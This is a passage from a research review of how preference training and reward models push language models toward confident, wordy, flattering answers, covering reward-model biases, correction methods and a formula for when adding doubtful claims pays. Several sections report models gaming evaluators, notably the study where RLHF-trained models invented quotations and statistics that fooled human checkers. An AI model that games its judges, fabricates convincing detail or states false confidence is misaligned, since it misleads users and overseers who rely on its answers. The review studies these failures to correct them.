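The models also usually produced plain statements. Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, Llama-2 and Claude models on 284 multiple-choice exam questions. When the prompt didn't ask for a level of certainty or an explanation, only 5% of the answers gave any sign of how sure the model was. When the models did express certainty, they were right 53% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. Models like these would often mislead people who rely on confident answers.

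To find out where the confident tone came from, Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and emphatic phrases in four public preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train its reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, plain texts were chosen 9% more often than emphatic ones. Hedged texts were chosen 8% less often than emphatic texts and 9% less often than plain ones.

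The data therefore shows a fairly small bias against hedges and no sign of a preference for emphasis. Some of this bias may not come from people, since one of the four datasets is synthetic. We also can't tell from the counts whether a hedged text lost because of the hedge or because it was also a worse answer.

The gaps between the reward model's scores are much larger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 points means the plain opening would beat the hedged one 99.7% of the time. The formula also gives the plain opening a 96% chance of beating the emphatic one, although the players relied on both about equally. But the reward model scored only the opening words, which were also all the players saw. It was trained on complete answers, so these scores may overstate how much it would penalize a hedge in a full response. Current reward models need to be tested for bias separately.

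Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 at different stages of training. The pretrained and SFT versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences did the opposite. This fits a bias against hedges in preference data, although less hedging alone doesn't explain why the model used more emphatic phrases.

All of Zhou and colleagues' players lived in the United States and read English, and people in other cultures use hedges differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overreliance in other languages too.

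### Citations as a sign of reliability

Citing sources can also make an answer look reliable. Miroyan and colleagues found that users favored answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. They then had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Users apparently gave answers nearly as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

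These are correlations in votes, so users may have preferred heavily cited answers for some other reason. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled studies and notes that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly.

Researchers seem to judge citations more critically. *SciArena* found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the claims. Hou and colleagues found that one standard deviation more citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while more diverse sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win. They found both tendencies again in 169 comparisons by PhD-level raters from another dataset.

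The raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources and could judge the subject matter. This probably partly explains why they responded differently from the general public, but they also judged different questions and answers. Their choices still suggest that raters don't inevitably prefer more citations.

### When a hedge is worth including

Raters are often right to prefer a direct answer. If two responses both correctly give Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, the one without "I'm not sure, but" is better because it doesn't prompt readers to check a correct answer. Preferring the response without the hedge is a mistake only if the answer is doubtful.

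The scoring system that Zhou and colleagues used in a later version of their game makes this easy to calculate. Players gained one point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, relying on it earns an average of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, a hedge that makes the player look it up lowers the average score by 0.8 points. If the chance is only 20%, the same hedge raises the average by 0.6 points. Hedging improves the average score when the chance is below 50%. If the player lost three points for a wrong answer instead of one, that threshold would rise to 75%, so more hedging makes sense when mistakes are more harmful.

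Rejecting hedged answers can also be a reasonable way to avoid wrong ones. On the exam questions Zhou and colleagues used, the models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for emphatic ones. But training on raters' choices makes the model hedge less even where a hedge is justified.

In the later version of the game, players saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 new people for each of three groups and left out the lowest-scoring fifth. In the first group, Marvin hedged when it was wrong and sounded certain when it was right, and players made the right decision 97% of the time. In the second, Marvin hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 66% of the time in the early rounds, but 98% once the hedges became accurate.

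In the third group, Marvin instead sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players at first made 76% of their decisions correctly, more than those who had seen unnecessary hedges, but reached only 86% in the later rounds. The false confidence had a more lasting effect, and players began to trust some of Marvin's hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

A more recent experiment tested detail and hedges separately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed recorded conversations to 210 people. In each conversation, a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. The participants knew what the person wanted, but most couldn't see which piece the system had chosen. They had to decide from its message whether to accept the move. About 36% of the moves were correct.

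| Message from the AI system | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| With the description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 50.2% | 60.1% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't distinguish right from wrong moves at all. A precise description helped them reject wrong moves without making the system sound less confident. They could compare the description with the piece the person had asked for. Someone reading a biography of a stranger usually has nothing to compare the details with, so such detail can make a false answer more persuasive.

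Hedges helped further when Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to place them on about half of the wrong moves. A deployed system wouldn't have those answers, so they also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which put them on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Participants accepted those 13 correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the messages had the same descriptions without hedges. The size of this drop is uncertain because it is based on so few moves.

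The model also gave many wrong moves without a hedge. Participants accepted these unhedged mistakes 62% of the time, compared with 56% in the group that saw descriptions but no hedges. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but we would expect it if people who have seen a system hedge take its unhedged answers as more certain.

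## What reward models and automated judges favor

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so a reward model or an automated judge usually scores most of the answers. Its preferences come partly from human choices, but they can be stronger than people's preferences or even the opposite of them.

A reward model can pick up any visible feature that preferred answers tend to share, whether or not raters cared about it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had structure such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model could see nothing except this feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in scores that best fits those choices is

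$$r(\text{structured}) - r(\text{unstructured}) = \log\frac{0.655}{0.345} = 0.64$$

The reward model adds this bonus to every structured answer, including those that people would have preferred as plain prose. It always scores the structured answer higher when two answers are otherwise equal, although people chose the structured one only about two-thirds of the time. A language model in training can then earn the bonus on any prompt by writing a list. Accuracy is harder to reward because the reward model may not be able to distinguish true claims from false ones.

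### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama 7B models by reinforcement learning on three sets of preference pairs, and answers became longer with all three. WebGPT contains long answers ranked by people, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately worse one.

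To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin:

$$\text{share not due to length} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\Delta R_b \,\big/ \sum_b n_b}{\Delta R}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the overall gain in average reward, $\Delta R_b$ is the gain among answers in bin $b$, and $n_b$ is the number of answers in that bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

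They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer at the target length $L$ earns 1, and one of half that length earns 0.5. The last two columns below give win rates against the SFT model:

| Preference pairs | Average length in tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
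|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that doesn't use the content of an answer did about as well as a trained reward model. The high share for Stack may be partly an artifact, since its SFT answers were already close to the maximum length.

Automated judges decided these win rates, and they may favor length too, but that preference can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight SFT answers per question and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model prevented repetitive padding, so the model could only lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

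The pairs favored longer answers only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned little about WebGPT answers besides their length. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

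Developers have since built preference data to remove this bias, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard for reward models. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

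One test used grade-school math problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a wordier version of the correct one. The correct and incorrect answers averaged 171 and 184 words, and the wordy version averaged 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often picked it when it was wordy, which suggests that the model was responding to length. Several of the newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes preferred the concise incorrect answer to the wordy correct one.

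So it is no longer safe to assume that a reward model favors long answers, but the newer ones don't generally favor short answers either. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, scores from the leading Skywork model still rose with length, though the rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. The extra content in longer answers may explain part of this correlation.

### Confidence and hedges

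Reward models have been more consistent about hedging. Zhou and colleagues found low scores for hedged openings, but they used a single reward model and gave it only the first words of each answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested complete responses from the original RewardBench pairs, changing only the stated confidence. The researchers told the reward model that responses would state a confidence from 0 to 10, then added a random score to the end of each one, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

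When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the benchmark marks the response as good or bad. When the good response had a low score and the bad one a high score, the models picked the bad response much more often than they did without the numbers.

One of the models in this test was a DPO-trained language model, which can act as a reward model if $s(y)$ from the DPO loss is used as its score. It also preferred high confidence. Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. The SFT models gave a broad range of scores, while the models trained by DPO or reinforcement learning gave mostly high ones.

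A number at the end of a response is an unusual way to express doubt. Fein and colleagues tested ordinary wording. They took questions on general knowledge, reasoning and math and put each answer in two forms, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible responses in this order:

$$r(\text{correct, direct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

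This order fits the trivia game, where a hedge helped players only if the answer was likely to be wrong.

All five reward models got the last step wrong, preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Accuracy at choosing correct answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. The newer models had the same fault as the old DeBERTa model, though they differed from it on length.

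The preference for assertive answers matters most when the language model can't answer the question. Suppose it samples four answers and all are wrong. One will still be ranked highest, and an answer that includes a hedge will tend to rank below the others. Reinforcement learning or DPO then makes the more assertive wrong answer more likely. Removing errors from the training prompts wouldn't prevent this, because the false claims come from the model's own samples.

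The test was limited to hedges that used one fixed phrase and answers short enough to mark as right or wrong. A reward model may respond differently to a biography that contains one hedge among thirty plain claims. Fein and colleagues also scored existing answers without training a language model on the results.

### Where model preferences differ from human ones

A reward model that favors confident answers could be reproducing its raters' preferences. To check for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human and model preferences on the same pairs of answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible. The features were length, structure, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote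 counted as the human preference.

Four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons overall. The gap varied a great deal by feature:

- Structure: the reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked it about as much. Disagreement was only around 15%.
- Length: the models chose the padded version in 60.1% of pairs, and disagreement with people was substantial.
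- Jargon: the models liked technical wording far more than people did, and disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs.
- Vagueness: the models again had a much stronger preference than people, with disagreement above 50%.
- Flattering agreement: the models preferred it slightly less often than people, but disagreed with them on about 40% of individual pairs.

Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with being the human choice and +0.36 with being the reward model's choice. Some of this gap is expected, because a slight lean in the data can decide every close comparison a reward model makes, but that can't explain the change of sign. In the Skywork pairs, annotators chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts write better answers and also use technical terms. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only the jargon,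 people preferred answers with less of it, but the reward models still gave higher scores to answers with more.

The preference for vagueness means these models don't always reward specific detail. Rewarding safe statements such as "Exercise supports health" could raise factual precision. People judged these pairs on questions about scientific research, where they had good reason to want specifics.

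Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The three chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and their choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness. General-purpose language models therefore rank answers differently from people, a concern that also applies to AlpacaEval's judge.

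*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested reward models on real votes instead of rewritten answers. It used 1,000 comparisons selected from 140,000 on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. In each, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the user preferred the shorter one. Five reward models agreed with the user only 32.8% of the time on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%.

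These are deliberately hard cases. A rule that always picked the longer answer would score zero on them, but it might do well on the votes that Liu and colleagues left out. The result shows that reward models often favor length and formatting when these conflict with what a user wants. It doesn't show how often such conflicts arise or whether the users' choices were more accurate.

### Correcting the reward model

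Researchers have tried to fix these preferences by changing the training pairs, adjusting the scores or editing the reward model's internal representation. Leng and colleagues proposed two methods, one that changes the training pairs and one that adjusts the scores, and named both after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.

PPO-M continues training the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence scores. In the notation of the DPO loss, it minimizes

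$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high}) - r(y_w,\text{low})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low}) - r(y_l,\text{high})\big)\Big]$$

This teaches the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during reinforcement learning:

$$r' = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

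Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $c$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 and states a confidence of 0.9 ends up with 1.9. One that scores 0.5 ends up with 0.1 if it states the same confidence, but 0.9 if it states a confidence of 0.1.

Both methods narrowed the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, generally without making the models less accurate. On math word problems, PPO-M reduced the Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither method checks whether a response is true. PPO-M treats the preferred response as deserving confidence, and PPO-C does the same for any response with an above-average score. If raters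 prefer a false answer or the reward model scores it highly, these methods will reward the model for expressing confidence in it.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation, with no retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from it. They collect these lists for hedged answers ($h^+$) and for the same answers without the hedge ($h^-$), and take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

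$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

This gives the direction in which hedging moves the representation. The null-space correction then removes whatever part of a response lies along that direction:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The strength of the correction is $\alpha$, and setting $\alpha = 1$ completely removes the component of $h$ along $p$. The final score is usually a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h + b$, in which case the correction changes it by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. Here $p^\top h$ measures how much the response looks like a hedged one, and $w^\top p$ measures how much weight the reward model gives to hedging. The score changes only if both are nonzero.

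The correction reduced the penalty on hedges in all five models. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for length narrowed the gap between concise and wordy answers, and average accuracy was 69.3%.

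However, a bias can share a direction with useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose a low, medium or high confidence label for an answer, and measured how well its choice correlated with whether it was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. The reward models also endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise get right, and the method couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

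Retraining on rewritten answers gave similarly uneven results. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement, where the models hadn't been more biased than people before retraining.

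That last result suggests choosing corrections according to what a reward model actually gets wrong. BiasReducer attempts this for seven features, among them length, confidence and hedging. For each feature $a$, Liu and colleagues estimate a direction $C_a$ in which the representation changes along with the feature, then adjust the weights of the final sum:

$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

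The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $C_a$ points along $p$ and $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, this gives the same scores as the null-space correction, because subtracting a direction from the weights has the same effect as subtracting it from the representation. But Liu and colleagues use a different method to find the direction and decide which edits to use. For each new dataset, they select the features that most affect the reward scores, without looking at which answers people preferred.

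On the 1,000 Arena votes, the combined edits raised the reward models' average agreement with users from 32.8% to 50.8%, about what random guessing would achieve on these pairs. The edits removed much of the models' bias toward length and formatting, but the models still couldn't reliably predict which response users preferred.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of one of the reward models. The average length of Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original and to 285 with the edited version. An automated judge rated the quality of its answers 4.29 out of 10 after training with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. For Llama-3.2-3B, the quality ratings were nearly equal, but training with the edited version led to shorter answers with less flattery. The judge rated quality, wordiness and flattery, so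 these results don't show whether the answers contained fewer false claims.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Surface features overlap, and a correction aimed at one of them can make another more profitable. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a common remedy for long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using the leading Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

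$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}(y)}{100}$$

They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. Without a penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. These are the averages at the two ends of the range:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
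| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions it had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only response length and exam scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

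At the strongest setting, the length penalty deducts about 0.7 points for the nine or so tokens of "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", on top of whatever the reward model already takes off for sounding unsure. The model can recover those points by stating the answer flatly. This explains the rise in confidence more easily than the loss of accuracy, which might also come from leaving out steps that helped the model reach the right answer. Either way, the penalty was responsible, since the runs without it showed no decline in accuracy.

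Length can also correlate with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a preference for short answers could also favor agreement. In the training experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change flattery.

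Standard benchmarks can miss such shifts because they score a fixed collection of answers, while training moves the language model toward answers that may be rare in that collection. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the fixed answers can rule out such shifts, even if the true quality of each answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model and the benchmark the same and changes only the reference model at the start of training. It gives four cases with identical benchmark results but different outcomes. In one case the correction works, in another it works but shifts a second bias, in a third it shifts the bias without improving the answers, and in a fourth it makes the answers worse.

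The way to test a corrected reward is to train a model with it, or at least use it to select among many samples, and then measure accuracy along with features the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery at a minimum. None of the 30 bias-correction works they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias was gone and hadn't moved to another feature, and none measured confidence in the answers that training or selection produced.

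They also retested two published corrections by having reward models choose the best of many samples. An adjustment for length cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection happens among answers to the same prompt, and there all four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the adjustment, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. The null-space correction did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both that method and the retest, so the result still needs an independent check.

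## How training for preferred answers adds false claims

Rewarding detail can make a model state more falsehoods even if the judge does not favor them. The effect depends largely on how likely each extra claim is to be true and how often the judge catches a mistake. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these two factors interact.

Suppose a language model has written a short biography and could add one more claim, such as a date of birth. The claim is true with probability $p$. If the judge notices nothing wrong, the claim earns $g$ points, whether it is true or false. The judge catches a false claim with probability $d$, and the claim then costs $l$ points instead. On average, the claim changes the score by

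$$g\,\big(1-(1-p)d\big) - l\,(1-p)d \;=\; g - (1-p)\,d\,(g+l)$$

so adding it pays when $(1-p)\,d\,(g+l) < g$.

Let $g=1$ and $l=3$, so one caught error cancels three successful claims. If the judge catches 20% of false claims, every claim is worth adding. Even a claim that is certainly false earns one point 80% of the time and loses three points 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.2 points. If the judge catches 80%, only claims with $p$ above about 0.69 are worth adding.

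A biography with ten claims, each 90% likely to be true, has an expected factual precision of 90%. Adding five claims that are each 30% likely to be true lowers it to 70%. On average, the five added claims raise the score by 2.2 points with the lax judge and lower it by 6.2 points with the strict judge.

A catch rate of 20% may be realistic for hurried raters. Even if every factual error they marked was real, crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues caught only about a fifth of the ordinary responses that contained errors and 9% of the assertive responses that did. These figures count responses rather than claims, and the researchers checked only a few responses.

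Some of the answers the language model samples make more claims than others, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the model doesn't need to calculate any of this. Real judges compare whole answers instead of adding up points, and they may dislike padding, so the formula doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

### Ordinary DPO in the FLAME experiments

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by comparing their SFT model with the same model after DPO on instruction-following pairs alone. The DPO model is the conventional baseline that wrote the ten-point biography of McAndrew. It was more helpful by AlpacaEval's standard, winning 72.9% of comparisons against the SFT model. Its answers to those prompts were also longer, averaging 1,470 compared with 897 (the unit appears to be characters). When asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, the SFT model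 listed names, while the DPO model added details about each one.

The table gives averages per answer, with the SFT model first and the DPO model second. The last column is calculated from the change in the number of claims.

| Prompts | Factual precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share of net added claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 44.7%, 42.3% | 21.1, 24.6 | 26.8, 35.0 | 30% |
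| Alpaca Fact | 38.6%, 41.6% | 16.7, 22.9 | 29.0, 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | 54.4%, 52.9% | 21.2, 28.1 | 25.8, 26.8 | 87% |

On biographies, DPO added 11.7 claims per answer, of which 3.5 were correct and 8.2 were wrong. The SFT model had also judged the training answers, and it probably detected few invented details, since a model that can't produce the right date will also have trouble detecting a wrong one.

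Alpaca Fact is an exception, with precision rising by 3 points. The DPO model added wrong claims on these prompts too, but about half of the net addition was correct, compared with 37% of the SFT model's claims. Precision rose despite the extra errors because the added claims were more accurate than the existing ones.

One possible reason is that a model has learned few facts about obscure people, so it has little to add to their biographies, while questions about broad subjects leave more to add. Another is that the added text differed. Biographies became 22% longer and contained 24% more claims, so the extra text was about as dense with claims as before. Alpaca Fact answers became 64% longer but contained only 26% more claims, so much of the extra text may have been explanation. Lin and colleagues didn't test either reason.

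They also ran ordinary DPO on a second SFT model, trained partly on self-generated answers. Precision on biographies fell again, from 49.5% to 46.3%, and about 31% of the net added claims were correct. But precision rose from 41.4% to 43.9% on Alpaca Fact and from 54.2% to 55.0% on FAVA. In both experiments, preference training made this model less accurate on biographies, where many subjects were obscure. Its effects on more varied questions were small and mixed, so the results don't show that preference training makes models less accurate in general.

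The differences are also small, and the table has no margins of error. Both comparisons start from the same pretrained model, so the independent retraining of October 2026 is an important check.

Llama-2-Chat 70B, Meta's own chat version of the model, averaged 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 wrong ones per biography, with a precision of 33.2%. It made 8.6 more errors and stated 1.2 fewer correct facts per biography than the DPO baseline, yet the AlpacaEval judge preferred its answers 66.2% of the time. This result shows that a judge can prefer an inaccurate model, but not which training stage was responsible for the errors, because Meta used its own data for both SFT and preference training.

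### When averages and totals disagree

The FAVA row looks contradictory because precision fell by 1.5 points even though seven of every eight net added claims were correct. Dividing the average number of correct claims by the average number of all claims instead gives an increase from 45% to 51%.

The two calculations weight the answers differently. The reported score works out precision for each answer and then averages over prompts, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. Dividing the totals gives every claim the same weight, so long answers dominate. A made-up example with two prompts shows how the results can move in opposite directions:

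| | Short answer | Long answer | Average of the two scores | All claims pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 of 5 correct | 18 of 45 correct | 70% | 46% |
| After training | 6 of 10 correct | 36 of 60 correct | 60% | 60% |

Training made the short answer worse and the long one better. The average score fell by 10 points, while the pooled score rose by 14.

Something similar may have happened on FAVA. Before DPO, the average score was 54% and the pooled score 45%, so answers with many claims tended to be less accurate than those with few. DPO may have improved some long answers while adding doubtful details to short ones, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

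Both calculations are valid. The average score measures the accuracy a user can expect from a typical answer, and the pooled score measures the accuracy of a claim drawn at random from all the answers. On Biography and Alpaca Fact, both scores move in the same direction.

### Answers that become harder to check

The judge's catch rate is fixed in the illustration, but training could lower it by making wrong answers more convincing, which would increase the expected reward for each doubtful claim. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024).

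The first task used two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading test. A Llama-2 7B model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model based on human judgments of such arguments. In the second task, a different 7B model wrote programs and earned a reward if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

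The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and didn't know which version of the model had produced it. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. In the last two columns, the first figure is from before reinforcement learning and the second from after it:

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
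|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. For a fair comparison in the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the reward from Arena votes, evaluators caught 53% of these wrong answers before training and only 30% after it. In the illustration, with $g=1$ and $l=3$, that change would lower the threshold at which a claim is worth adding from $p=0.53$ to $p=0.16$.

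The model was persuasive partly because it invented details. In one example, it was asked how redirecting money toward open-access journals would affect publishing, and it wrongly chose the answer that publishers would have more funds. Before training, it defended this choice with a vague argument about cost savings, but after training it produced supposed quotations with named researchers and dollar amounts. An evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

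However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. During training on the reading task, the program cut each passage off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages, so they could judge only how an argument sounded. The model supplied as the starting point for reinforcement learning chose answer B in 88.5% of cases.

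Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the reward from Arena votes, this time giving both the language model and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance.

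Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because human raters can't check long documents either. But a developer would normally give the language model the text it has to answer questions about, so the original experiment is poor evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people.

It is more informative about cases where the model lacks the answer and the reward can't check it. A request for a biography of an obscure actress can be one of these, since the model and the judge may both lack a record of her marriages. The model can then earn a higher reward only by writing something more convincing. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their run with shortened passages can't show whether the arguments became more persuasive while accuracy stayed flat. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that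 the code had shortened about a third of its problems.

### Truthfulness before and after preference training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested models at each stage of a more ordinary training process. They trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses (SFT), then trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by DPO.

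They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The models had to pick the correct answer from four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all models and both training methods. This figure is apparently a share of the original accuracy rather than a drop in percentage points.

Li and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the decline in accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence against preference training than it first appears. Reinforcement learning and DPO started from models that had already become less accurate. Another language model had written the responses in this dataset, so the result fits better with the harm that SFT on off-policy responses can do. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model adds more false details when it writes freely.

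Lin and colleagues had their models write answers to TruthfulQA and scored the answers by how closely the wording matched reference answers. After ordinary DPO, one of their two scores fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and the other rose from 0.20 to 0.54. They suspect the scores moved in opposite directions because the two models' answers differed in length, so the scores don't clearly show whether DPO made the answers more or less truthful.

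### Errors from pretraining and from right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, which puts little weight on human preferences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that the statistics of pretraining first produce false statements, and that benchmarks then reward models for guessing.

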